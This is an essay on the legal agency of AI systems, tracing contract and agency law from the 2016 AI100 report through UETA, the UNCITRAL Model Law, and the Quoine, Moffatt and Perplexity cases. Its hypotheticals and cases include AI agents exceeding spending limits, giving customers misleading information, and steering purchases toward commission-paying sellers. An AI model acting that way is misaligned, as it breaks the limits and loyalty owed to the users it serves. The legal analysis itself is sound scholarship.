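# The legal agency of AI systems acting for people: a question from the 2016 AI100 report

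## What the 2016 report asked, and the law of agency behind it

The legal agency of AI systems is a question about responsibility, namely whose act it is when software does something on a person's behalf, such as ordering goods or accepting a price. People have always delegated such business to other people, and the law of agency, which governs the arrangement, is centuries old. In that law, the person who delegates is the principal and the person who acts for them is the agent. Computer scientists use "agent" differently, and by "AI agent" they mean software that carries out tasks for someone with little or no human review of each step. Calling software an AI agent doesn't settle whether it can be an agent in the legal sense.

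In September 2016, the seventeen-member first Study Panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asked whether, and when, an AI system could act as "the agent of a person or corporation". AI100 is a Stanford University project that commissions a report on the state and effects of AI about every five years. The panel left the question open in its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*.

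### The passage in the report

The question appears in Section III, on law and policy, which AI100 also publishes as *Policy and Legal Considerations (Annotated)*. The section groups the legal issues that AI tends to raise under nine headings. One is agency, which is covered in three sentences, and the others are privacy, innovation policy, civil liability, criminal liability, certification, labor, taxation and politics.

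In the first sentence, the panel poses the question and says that it arises from the issues before it, most obviously liability. A few lines earlier, the panel had worried that courts might blame some human more or less arbitrarily for an AI system's unexpected behavior, or find nobody liable and leave the loss with a blameless victim. The panel then reports that regulators in the United States, Canada and elsewhere were already setting "the conditions under which software can enter into a binding contract". This does not answer the question, because a machine can help to make a contract without being anyone's agent. Lawyers treat the drink in a vending machine, for example, as an offer from the machine's owner, and the machine as the means of delivering it. Finally, the panel predicts that the more legally significant work AI does, "the greater the challenge to principles of agency under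 the law", but does not say which principles would fail or what should replace them.

AI100 described the list as largely about domestic policy in the United States. The panel agreed that attempts to regulate "AI" in general would be misguided, since AI is not one thing and its risks differ from one field to the next. The question about agency fits that view a little awkwardly, because agency law is general. The same basic rules cover a person buying phones and a person selling ships, so a ruling that software can or cannot be an agent would affect many industries at once.

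The passage's only footnote cites *Ensuring the Success of Contract Formation in Agent-Mediated Electronic Commerce* (2001), an article by the Canadian law professor Ian Kerr. Kerr had an answer to the panel's question, but understanding it requires some knowledge of agency law.

### Agency among humans

Agency involves a principal, an agent and a third party, who is on the other side of the deal. Balke and Eymann (2008), in *The Conclusion of Contracts by Software Agents*, say that agency arises when the principal authorizes the agent to create a legal relationship with the third party on the principal's behalf. If the agent follows its instructions, the resulting contract is between the principal and the third party, much as if the principal had made it in person. The relationship between principal and agent rests on consent and control. Both agree that the agent will act for the principal,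 and the principal keeps the right to give instructions along the way. A dealer who buys phones and resells them at a markup is not an agent, because he trades on his own account.

An agent's authority determines how far it can change the principal's legal position. Actual authority is the power that the principal has given the agent, by words or conduct towards the agent. It includes whatever the job ordinarily requires, so someone told to buy a phone may usually agree to a normal delivery charge. Apparent authority arises when the principal says or does something that leads a third party reasonably to believe that the agent has a certain power. The principal cannot deny that power afterwards, even after privately telling the agent the opposite. Kerr (1999), in *Spirits in a Material World*, a companion to the article that the panel cited, traces this rule to estoppel, the doctrine that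 stops people from going back on an appearance they created once somebody has relied on it. Because the appearance has to come from the principal, an agent cannot acquire apparent authority just by claiming to have it.

If an agent acts without authority, the principal can later ratify the act by accepting it. The law then treats the act as authorized from the start, and the principal takes on its burdens as well as its benefits. Ratification works only if the agent claimed to be acting for someone else. If the third party never suspected that a principal existed, the principal cannot ratify an unauthorized deal, because the third party meant to deal only with the agent.

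Agents also owe duties to their principals. The NYU Information Law Institute's *AI and Agency Law* identifies loyalty and care as the central ones. Loyalty means putting the principal's interests first, so an agent buying something for a principal may not take a secret commission from the seller. Care means doing the job competently. An agent must also stay within its actual authority, and must compensate the principal for breaking any of these duties. An agent who exceeds its authority can be liable to the third party as well, because anyone who claims to act for a principal implicitly promises that the authority exists. If the principal is not bound by the contract, the third party can recover its loss from the agent.

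Suppose Ana asks Ben to buy her a phone and tells him to spend at most $500. Ben goes to a shop, says he is buying for Ana, and agrees to pay $900. He has no actual authority to agree to that price.

Now suppose that Ana has dealt with this shop for years, has told the staff that Ben does her buying, and has always paid for his orders, including ones at similar prices. The shop can reasonably believe that Ben is allowed to agree to $900. He therefore has apparent authority, and the contract binds Ana. She owes the shop $900 and can claim her loss from Ben, which on the simplest calculation is the $400 above her limit.

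If the shop has never heard from Ana and has only Ben's word, there is no apparent authority and the contract does not bind her. It does not bind her at $500 either, since the shop never agreed to sell at that price. The shop's claim is against Ben. If Ben had had authority, the shop would have received $900, so if it can now sell the phone for only $820, he owes it $80. If Ana accepts the phone anyway, knowing the price, she ratifies the purchase and owes the $900 herself. If the shop knew about her limit, it has no claim against either of them unless she ratifies, because nobody misled it.

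### Kerr's proposal

Kerr started with software that did work like Ben's. In Kasbah, an experimental marketplace at the MIT Media Lab in the 1990s, a user who wanted to buy something created a program, gave it a desired price, a highest acceptable price and a deadline, and sent it to bargain with sellers' programs. After two programs agreed on a deal, their owners still had to complete it themselves. Kerr expected that step to disappear, so that no human would need to review the deal or even know about it.

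Ordinary contract law had trouble with this because a contract needs at least two persons who have the legal capacity to contract and have agreed on something. A program is not a person, has no legal capacity and cannot intend to commit itself. Lawmakers were dealing with the problem by treating the program as a tool. The United Nations model law on electronic commerce and the draft uniform acts for the United States and Canada all attributed a program's messages to the person using it, though their wording differed. The notes to the Canadian draft stated, "An electronic agent is a tool, not an agent in law." Kerr, whose research the body behind that draft had helped to fund, thought most of these rules went too far.

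Kerr worried about deals that nobody on the user's side wanted. He imagined a factory's purchasing program that has to weigh dwindling supplies against the cost of warehouse space, the rate of production and a preference for certain suppliers. Sooner or later, some combination of these priorities will lead it to make an offer that is logical but that its owner would never have made. A supplier realizes this and quickly accepts. Between humans, the law of mistake might release the owner. Kerr argued that a pure attribution rule treats the program's offer as the owner's, so there is no mistake to correct, and programs acquire "an unlimited power to bind those who use them".

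That may overstate the danger. A seller who misprints his price list can plead mistake against a buyer who noticed, and it is not obvious why a seller whose program misprices the goods should be worse off. Ooi's *Contracts Formed by Software* takes roughly this position, arguing that people should be responsible for what their software represents unless the other side knows of the mistake. Kerr's example still shows that attribution needs some limit.

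Kerr proposed to take the limit from the external side of agency law, which governs relations between principal and third party. The internal side consists of the duties between principal and agent. He wanted legislation to deem the program an agent for the external side only. The user would then answer for deals within the authority that she gave the program or appeared to give it, and could ratify others. The rule against ratification by hidden principals would have the useful side effect of encouraging users to disclose that a program was doing the bargaining.

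Kerr considered treating software as a person but rejected the idea as costly and unnecessary. The law already allows minors to act as agents in contracts that they could not make for themselves, because the principal's intention is the one that counts. He found an older precedent in ancient Rome, where slaves had no legal personality and yet conducted much of the city's commerce. Roman law also shows how such an arrangement can be abused. A slave's contract bound the other party to the master, but it bound the master only if he had authorized it beforehand. An unscrupulous master could therefore send out a slave without specific orders and honor only the contracts that favored him.

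Kerr's scheme does not entirely escape this problem. A user whose program exceeds its authority could ratify the good deals and disown the bad ones. A human principal can do the same, but the third party can then sue the human agent. Kerr also assumed that programmed devices would not, for the time being, receive ambiguous instructions. That assumption is now out of date, because people instruct AI agents in ordinary sentences. An instruction to spend "at most $500", for example, does not settle whether the limit includes tax and delivery.

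### What software cannot obviously supply

If software takes Ben's place, some of the law for human agents still applies fairly easily. Apparent authority depends on what Ana led the shop to believe, and ratification depends on what she does afterwards, so what goes on inside the agent doesn't matter to either. Ana can also control the software, at least in the sense that she can set a limit and change it. Difficulties arise with what the law expects of the agent itself.

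One objection concerns consent. Kerr, relying on a standard English treatise, answered that a principal can confer authority unilaterally, perhaps even without the agent's knowledge. Balke and Eymann disagreed, saying that the common law requires the agent to accept the role, while civil law countries (those whose law descends from Roman law through written codes) require at least a natural ability to understand what the act involves. The more basic, underlying objection is that agency law applies only to legal persons. Kerr had conceded this, which is why he wanted legislation.

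Duties are harder still, because behaving as a duty requires is different from owing the duty. Engineers can try to build a program that behaves as a loyal and careful agent would, and researchers at the NYU Information Law Institute study how AI systems might comply with such duties. But if a shopping program steers Ana towards a seller that pays the program's maker a commission, she has no claim against the program and has to find one against the maker.

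Software also has no separate patrimony, the civil law term for a person's own assets and debts, as Dahiyat (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. If Ben has a bank account, he can pay something toward a judgment against him, but a program has nothing of its own to pay with.

The program's lack of assets probably matters most, because the rules for human agents depend on the agent paying in the end. If Ben has apparent authority, Ana pays the shop and recovers from Ben. If he doesn't, the shop recovers from Ben directly. When a program with no assets replaces Ben, Ana has no one to recover from in the first case, and the shop has no one in the second. Balke and Eymann objected that Kerr's scheme leaves the principal with no recourse when the program oversteps, but the shop is in the same position whenever Ana escapes the contract. Either the user or the third party therefore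 bears the loss, depending on which of them the rule protects, unless the law finds somebody else to share it.

### Three questions in one

The panel's question therefore contains three, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

1. **Can an act of software bind a person?** If a program agrees to pay $900 and no human saw the deal, there may or may not be a contract. Statutes on electronic commerce speak to this directly: Hoffman reads the American uniform act, in force in 49 states, as treating whatever the program did as the act of whoever deployed it.

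2. **Which person does it bind?** Ana is the user, the person who gave the AI agent its task. The program may have reached her through a deployer, the business that puts it before customers, and a provider, the company that makes or runs it, may have built the model that ignored her limit. Lawyers disagree about whether to reach the right one by calling the software a tool or by calling it an agent.

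3. **Could the law bind the software itself?** That would take some form of legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties, own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. Kerr saw no need for it. Those who propose it have to explain where the software would get the $900.

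## When a contract made by software binds the person using it

Before a court can make anyone pay for something a program bought, it must decide whether a contract made that way can be valid, whose act the program's acceptance was, and whether that person can get out of the contract because the program did something unexpected. Statutes settle the first question and much of the second. Lawyers disagree mostly about the third.

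### Validity

The main statute in the United States is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model text that every state except New York has enacted. It applies only where both sides have agreed to deal electronically, though a court may infer that agreement from their behavior. Under UETA, an "electronic agent" is a program that acts without review by an individual. Section 14 (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*) allows the electronic agents of two parties to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms. A program and a human can also form a contract. In both cases, ordinary law determines the contract's content.

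UETA's drafters wrote in their official comments that the intention needed to form a contract "flows from the programming and use of the machine". They did not suppose that the machine itself could intend anything. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* objects that this assumes the programmer and the user want roughly the same thing. If a company built a shopping agent to favor a particular merchant, the intention behind the programming would differ from the intention behind the use.

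The federal statute, E-SIGN (2000), is more guarded. Under section 7001(h) of the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The clause does not define those words, so a court has to look to other law to decide whether the condition holds. States that adopt UETA in its 1999 form may displace the federal rule, so the gap matters most in New York, whose own electronic signature law does not expressly provide for electronic agents.

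UETA's rule on attribution, the legal step of treating what software did as a particular person's act, is close to circular because section 9 makes an electronic record attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters' comments are more useful. Under them, a person's own acts include what their electronic agent does as "the tool" of that person, such as a computer sending out a purchase order when stock information falls within set parameters. Canada's uniform act rests on the same idea. The purchase order example is easy because the computer did exactly what its owner had set it up to do, whereas software that buys a phone for $900 on a $500 limit has gone outside its parameters.

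### Whose act it was

Article 7 of the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted in July 2024, provides a fuller rule. The commission's official guide, published with the text as UNCITRAL (2025), explains how the article should work. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but more than 90 states have enacted the commission's 1996 model law on electronic commerce, so its model laws tend to matter. The new one covers any computer system that can act without human review or intervention, including one that may respond differently to the same input. The drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they did not want to imply that software has a will of its own.

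The parties' own agreement comes first. They may have agreed on a procedure for attribution in a contract between themselves, or by accepting the rules of a trading platform, and if so that procedure governs. Otherwise, article 7 attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL wants courts to look for the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively, and suggests five factors:

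- who deployed the system;
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action;
- who benefited from the action;
- the nature and purpose of the contract;
- trade usages and the practices that the parties have established between themselves.

If Ana uses a shopping agent run by a large company, not all of these factors support attributing the purchase to her. The company controls far more of the system than she does and arguably deployed it. But Ana set it to buy a phone and would get the phone, and under the guide it does not matter who operates the system. A court would very probably attribute the purchase to her, even if she knew nothing of the individual steps. If she were buying for somebody else, the law of agency would decide whether the contract binds that person.

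Under article 7, a court may not refuse to attribute an action to a person solely because the outcome was unexpected. On its own, this rule would come close to the unlimited power to bind that worried Kerr. The drafters could accept it because they separated attribution from liability. Attribution identifies the person behind the output, and other law determines what that person owes. Attribution also leaves open any claim that Ana has against the company running the system.

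### Acts that nobody expected

UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a party using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of what the system produces. Article 8, which softens this principle, is optional because the drafters were not convinced that a separate rule was necessary and some feared it would interfere with existing contract law. Where a country enacts it, the other party may not rely on the system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party also knew, or ought to have known, that the user did not expect it. If the action was an acceptance, the other party then cannot claim that it produced a contract. The article covers unexpected results from a system that works as designed, as well as those caused by programming errors or outside interference.

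What a user could reasonably have expected depends on the type of transaction, on trade practice and, to some extent, on what she was told about the system. As it becomes better known that AI agents break their limits, it therefore becomes harder for a user to show that she could not have expected her agent to do so. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, raise a similar worry about the American law of mistake, asking whether the risk of an AI agent ignoring its instructions is so well known that customers accept it just by using one.

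The American statute, UETA, has its own error rule in section 10, which the Maine Legislature publishes as *Effect of change or error*. An individual may undo an electronic record that resulted from an error she made "in dealing with the electronic agent of a person", if that agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. Among other conditions, she must take reasonable steps to return what she received and must not have benefited from it. An obvious example is a customer who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website that has no confirmation page.

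Stern and Greenwood read the section more broadly. They think a customer whose own AI agent orders 100 self-heating mugs instead of one can reverse the purchase if the agent gave her no way to prevent or correct the mistake. They advise companies that make such agents to let customers review each purchase before it becomes final. The advice is sensible, but the wording of the section counts against their reading. It concerns an error made by the individual, and here the software made the error. It also has the goods go back to the "person" whose electronic agent the customer was dealing with, a description that fits the seller much better than the maker of her own shopping agent. Proskauer suggests only that section 10 "may be relevant" to misunderstood prompts and hallucinations.

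It is hard to see why a seller whose own website worked perfectly should have to take back the mugs, even if one defends the broad reading by treating a badly worded instruction as the customer's error in dealing with the provider's program. UNCITRAL's drafters dealt with human typing errors and unexpected output separately, the first in an older convention and the second in article 8.

Where UETA's error rule does not apply, the ordinary law of mistake does. Stern and Greenwood summarize the American test from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential digest of case law. A party may escape a contract if she was mistaken about one of its basic assumptions, the mistake materially hurt her and she does not bear the risk of it. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Their example is an AI agent that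 books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer who has a conference in Paris, Texas. A French hotel would not normally know that anything was wrong. If the agent included a note saying that she was coming for the conference in Texas, perhaps the hotel should have known.

### Quoine v B2C2

The "reason to know" test is much harder to apply when the other side is also software than when a hotel clerk reads the note. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

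Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98% of the market-making on it, using a program that constantly posted offers to buy and sell so that other traders had someone to deal with. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program to match. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped posting new offers to trade ether for bitcoin, and the existing offers ran down. On April 19, the exchange's software calculated from the few remaining offers that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

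That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its software normally worked out prices from the other offers on the exchange, but when there were too few, it used a fixed price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In thirteen trades, at 10 or 9.99999 bitcoin per ether, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, compared with about 12 at the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made completed orders irreversible. Quoine's main defense was the legal doctrine of mistake.

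The judges held by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party actually knew of the mistake. Equity, the body of law that judges developed to soften strict legal rules, has a more flexible rule, which applies if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. The majority doubted that the two customers had made a relevant mistake, because the programs had arrived at the prices as designed and the customers' error was to assume that the exchange would work properly.

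Even if that counted as a mistake, B2C2 had not known of it. B2C2's software was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. The majority therefore reasoned that a court should ask whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. The court considers his knowledge up to the moment of the contract, so someone who discovers a mistake after writing the program and leaves it running to profit from it cannot rely on his earlier ignorance. The programmer, B2C2 director Maxime Boonen, had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the software working and to protect the firm in unusual markets, and he learned of the glitch only after the trades.

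Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen came close to answering this at 6:15 the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not agree to accept whatever they do in circumstances this strange. He would have allowed the trades to be undone in equity, where a court can protect anyone who has bought the coins in the meantime. The majority rejected a similar test proposed by Quoine as artificial, reasoning that the traders had chosen a way of dealing that gave them no last look at the terms and had not bargained for one.

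The majority's approach gives traders more certainty, but oddly, it also protects programmers less if they consider who might accept an absurd price than if they never think about it.

### Programs whose output varies

The majority tied its reasoning to deterministic programs, but the language models behind today's AI agents can give different answers to the same request. The trial judge had already expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Looking at what the programmer knew made sense for B2C2 because Boonen had typed in the number 10. Nobody types in the price that a language model proposes in a negotiation. Its developers had no particular sale in mind, and the business using it may have given it only general instructions, so a court would learn very little from what any of them knew at the time.

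How much this matters depends on which side uses the AI agent. Under the Singapore test, a court examines what the party that wants to keep the bargain knew. If Ana's AI agent overpays a shop whose software lists phones at fixed prices, the shop's software is as deterministic as B2C2's, and a court can apply the test as it stands. The test is harder to apply when the shop also uses an AI agent that sets prices as it goes along. Even then, part of the test still applies. A shopkeeper who notices that AI buyers keep overpaying by mistake, and leaves his system running to profit from it, is in the same legal position whatever kind of software he uses.

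UNCITRAL considered a rule for establishing a party's state of mind when its software acts alone. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone deployed it. The drafters eventually left the matter to judges, so a court applying article 8 faces much the same difficulty as the court in Singapore. It has to decide what a shop ought to have known about a deal its software made overnight. Mance's test would be easier to apply to AI agents because it does not depend on how the software works.

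### The phone again

Suppose Ana tells an AI agent, instead of Ben, to buy her a phone for at most $500, and it buys one for $900 from a shop that charges everybody $900 for that model. Ana owes the shop $900. Under UETA the contract can be valid even though no human looked at it. Ana's lawyer might argue that a purchase over her limit was not her act, but UETA's drafters wrote that machines "programmed and used by people will bind the user", and under article 7 it would not matter that the purchase surprised her. Article 8 would not help her either, because the shop had no way of knowing about her limit, even if she could not have expected the agent to ignore it. The law of mistake would be little more help, because it is hard to call a normal price unconscionable.

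Ana was better off with Ben, because the contract did not bind her when the shop had only his word for his authority. With the AI agent, the shop can collect the full price from her without showing that she led it to believe the agent had authority. There is a fair argument for the difference, since Ana chose the agent and could perhaps have capped spending on the card it used, while the shop could do neither. Still, a rule that treats software as a mere tool gives the shop more protection than the law of agency gave it against a human agent who overspent.

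Now suppose the AI agent sends Ana's instruction with the order, so the shop receives a stated limit of $500 together with an acceptance at $900. Anyone reading the order would have questioned it. If Ana could not reasonably have expected the agent to do this, article 8 prevents the shop from relying on the acceptance, and she does not owe the $900. As with Ben, she probably does not owe $500 either. An American court could reach the same result through the law of mistake if it found that Ana did not bear the risk.

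Ana might have a harder time in Singapore. A court following the majority in *Quoine* could say that her mistake was about how her AI agent would behave, not about a term of the contract. She could reply that the programs in *Quoine* worked as designed, while hers did not follow her instructions. If the shop's software alone received the order, she would also have to show what the people behind that software knew. A program built to discard buyers' stated limits would be good evidence for her. If the programmer had never thought about such limits, she would probably lose.

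The shop could also try to remove the protection in advance. Article 8 applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, so an online marketplace's terms could make every order from a customer's AI agent final. UNCITRAL encourages parties to settle such matters beforehand, which is more suitable for two trading firms than for a consumer like Ana. For her, the Model Law defers to whatever consumer protection law her country has. UETA does not let the parties contract out of an individual's right under section 10 to undo an error. But on the narrower reading of that section, the right covers Ana's own slips on a shop's website but not her AI agent's errors.

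## Tool or agent, and which person answers for it

In the example of the $900 phone, Ana has to pay the shop, while the company whose AI agent ignored her limit may owe nobody anything. Whether that is right depends partly on what the AI agent is in law. Some lawyers see it as a tool, so they treat its acts as the acts of the person using it. Others think it does the work of a legal agent and would apply the parts of agency law that fit.

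### The tool view

American lawyers usually start from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which summarizes agency law. Under it, only a legal person can be a principal or an agent. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) quotes a comment in the Restatement that "it is not possible for an inanimate object or a nonhuman animal" to be either. The same comment classes computer programs, at present, as instrumentalities of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other faulty instrument.

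In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a man has trained his dog to fetch beer from the neighborhood store, and he pays for the beer later. He owes the store for the beer even if the dog goes without being told. He buys the beer himself by means of the dog, which isn't his agent.

Seng and Tan, who teach law in Singapore and Hong Kong, call this the instrumentality principle and think it makes agency law unnecessary for software. Courts did not need agency law when people used simpler machines to make contracts. An American court decided in 1933 that a coin-operated meter could sell gas with no human involved, and an English court later treated a garage's ticket machine as making a parking contract for the garage.

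They also doubt that agency law would work. A human agent implicitly promises third parties that they have authority to act for the principal, and a third party can sue the agent if that promise is false. Software cannot make such a promise. Letting the third party sue the user on it instead would make the user both principal and agent, and letting it sue the developer would make software companies their customers' agents. An AI agent may also consist of several smaller programs, and it is then unclear which one is the legal agent.

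In 2021, Seng and Tan also argued that software lacked true autonomy because it could not handle an arbitrarily wide variety of tasks, including new ones. That argument is weaker now that general-purpose models come much closer to doing so. But the Restatement's objection doesn't depend on ability. A child can be an agent because she is a person, and if her parent lets her shop online, her purchases can bind the parent. The computer she uses is not the parent's agent, however capable it is, because it is not a person.

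The Australian lawyer Adrian McCullagh defends the tool view in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026). He calls "AI agent" a functional label, because software cannot give legal assent, hold property or become a fiduciary (someone legally bound to put another's interests first). He also considers what happens when an outsider hijacks an AI agent, a difficult case for the tool view because a stolen tool is hardly serving its owner. He argues that a developer or deployer is ordinarily liable only if its own conduct contributed to the risk, for example through poor security. Some victims would then recover nothing, so he suggests that lawmakers consider compulsory insurance or strict liability, which does not require fault.

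Samir Chopra and Laurence White, the best-known advocates of treating software as a legal agent, argue that courts have reached odd results by treating machines as mere objects. Seng and Tan discuss one of their examples, a case about a coin-operated locker. The court ruled out a bailment, the legal relationship in which one person takes charge of another's goods, because a locker cannot consent to look after anything. This looks like a misuse of the tool view, because the company that installed the locker could consent, and the court should have asked whether it had.

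### Borrowing from agency law

Most people who want to borrow from agency law accept that software is not a person. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, called their 2024 article *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended. If software has no intentions, a company might avoid those rules by giving it work that employees used to do. Ayres and Balkin would therefore apply objective standards and ask whether the people who designed and deployed the program took reasonable care to reduce its risks. If a chatbot defamed someone, a court would look at the precautions the company took, not at what the chatbot "knew". Ayres and Balkin treat the people behind the program as its principals, who should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with software.

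In practice, this is fairly close to the tool view, since both make a human or a company answer for what the system does. But the tool view compares the system to something like a hammer, which nobody expects its owner to supervise, whereas someone who delegates to an assistant has to choose, instruct and check on the assistant.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law and the economics of delegation mainly to identify what can go wrong. An agent may know more than its principal, interpret instructions too freely, serve somebody else's interests or pass the work on to others. When the agent is human, principals deal with these problems by paying the agent well, monitoring them and suing them. Kolt doubts that these methods will work on AI agents, which act very quickly and make decisions that are hard to interpret. He argues for new liability rules and for making AI agents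 more visible to those who deal with them.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* draws some of its controls from software engineering. Their advantage over duties is that a control such as a spending cap on Ana's card will hold whether or not her AI agent understands it.

### What the choice changes

In contract law, treating the software as an agent could free some users from having to answer for every unplanned thing it does. Chopra and White see this as a point in favor of the agent view. If the software is a tool, Ana still answers for what it does when it exceeds her instructions, and the attribution rules in UETA and the UNCITRAL Model Law lead to much the same result.

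However, agency law might free fewer users than its supporters hope. If Ana tells a shop that an AI agent will be buying through her account, the shop can reasonably assume that the agent may spend her money, and she is bound through apparent authority. If the agent doesn't identify itself, the doctrine fits poorly, because the shop thinks it is dealing with Ana. It would be strange if she could escape the contract by revealing that software had placed the order.

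In tort, the law of wrongs such as negligence and defamation, the choice can have the opposite effect. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Someone who uses a tool is normally liable only for her own carelessness, though its maker may be liable for defects. So if Ana's AI agent posts a false accusation against a seller, she is better off if the law treats it as a tool. Even if the law treats it as an agent, a court might not hold her liable as an employer would be, because that liability depends on control over how the work is done, and she has little control over how the model works.

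The tool view is weakest on loyalty. Seng and Tan find it hard to see how software could owe fiduciary duties, and a toolmaker does not normally owe its customers loyalty either. Ana's claim over a hidden commission would have to rest on her contract with the provider or on consumer protection law.

A court could instead treat the provider as Ana's agent and the software as the provider's instrument. Seng and Tan think it would be "remarkable" to make software developers into agents. They are probably right about a company that sells a program and has nothing more to do with it. But a company that offers to shop for people, and runs the model while it shops, looks a lot like a buying agent. If it is one, it owes Ana loyalty, and she can claim the extra $400 from a party that, unlike the software, has money of its own. The provider's terms will presumably deny that it is anyone's agent. That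 would make Ana's case harder but would not settle it, because courts look at what the parties actually agreed to do.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Judges have had little opportunity to choose between these theories, and the best-known decision about a chatbot did not require them to. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already traveled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the refund. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

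The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, wrote that this "remarkable submission" in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity". Rivers found that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

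The phrase about a separate legal entity was Rivers's interpretation, not the airline's wording. Air Canada's actual argument would have been just as weak if a human had given the advice, because companies are generally responsible for what their representatives tell customers in the course of their work. Moffatt would probably have won whether the chatbot was considered a tool or an agent.

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, not contract. Rivers found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Customers did not have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The itemized fares actually give damages of $670.88.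 Two slips of $10 each went in the airline's favor.)

If the chatbot had made a binding promise, Air Canada would have had to keep it no matter how carefully the airline had tested the software. Under negligence law, however, a company that tests its chatbot thoroughly might avoid liability. Rivers did not have to decide how much testing would be enough, because Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked.

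### Amazon v. Perplexity

Air Canada was the only plausible defendant in Moffatt's case. When a customer uses her own AI agent to deal with a shop, at least two parties could be responsible for what it does, the customer and the agent's provider. The United States Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit had to choose between them in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the Amazon store. Perplexity chose not to have Comet send a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. After a cease-and-desist letter and technical blocks failed, Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law that carries civil and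 criminal liability, and a similar California statute.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), she found that Perplexity had likely accessed password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorization. The injunction never took effect because the appeal put it on hold, and the Ninth Circuit vacated it on August 4.

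The outcome depended on how the Assistant worked, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes in detail:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The browser on her own computer requests the page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
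4. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on what to do next on the page.
5. The Assistant carries them out in her browser, which contacts Amazon again if another page is needed.

Perplexity's servers therefore never communicated directly with Amazon's. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system. The Ninth Circuit concluded that the user entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not enter it merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The court also concluded that the Assistant could not be the one that entered, because "whoever" means a person and the Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

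The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), they worried that Amazon's theory could make users criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access, which they thought Congress was unlikely to have intended.

Calling the Assistant a tool rules it out as the party that accessed the website, but that party could still be the user or Perplexity. The user chose the goal, and Perplexity's servers directed the steps. The tool counted as hers because of the technical design, in which the browser ran on her device. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) warns that a court might treat an AI agent differently if it contacts a website without going through the user's device. A company could therefore change who legally enters the shop by moving the browser onto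 its own servers, even though Ana might notice no difference.

The reasoning is less convincing for the California statute, which also covers "causing" access. Perplexity's instructions arguably caused the browser to open each new page. The court accepted that this law defines access more broadly, but still saw the user as the one responsible.

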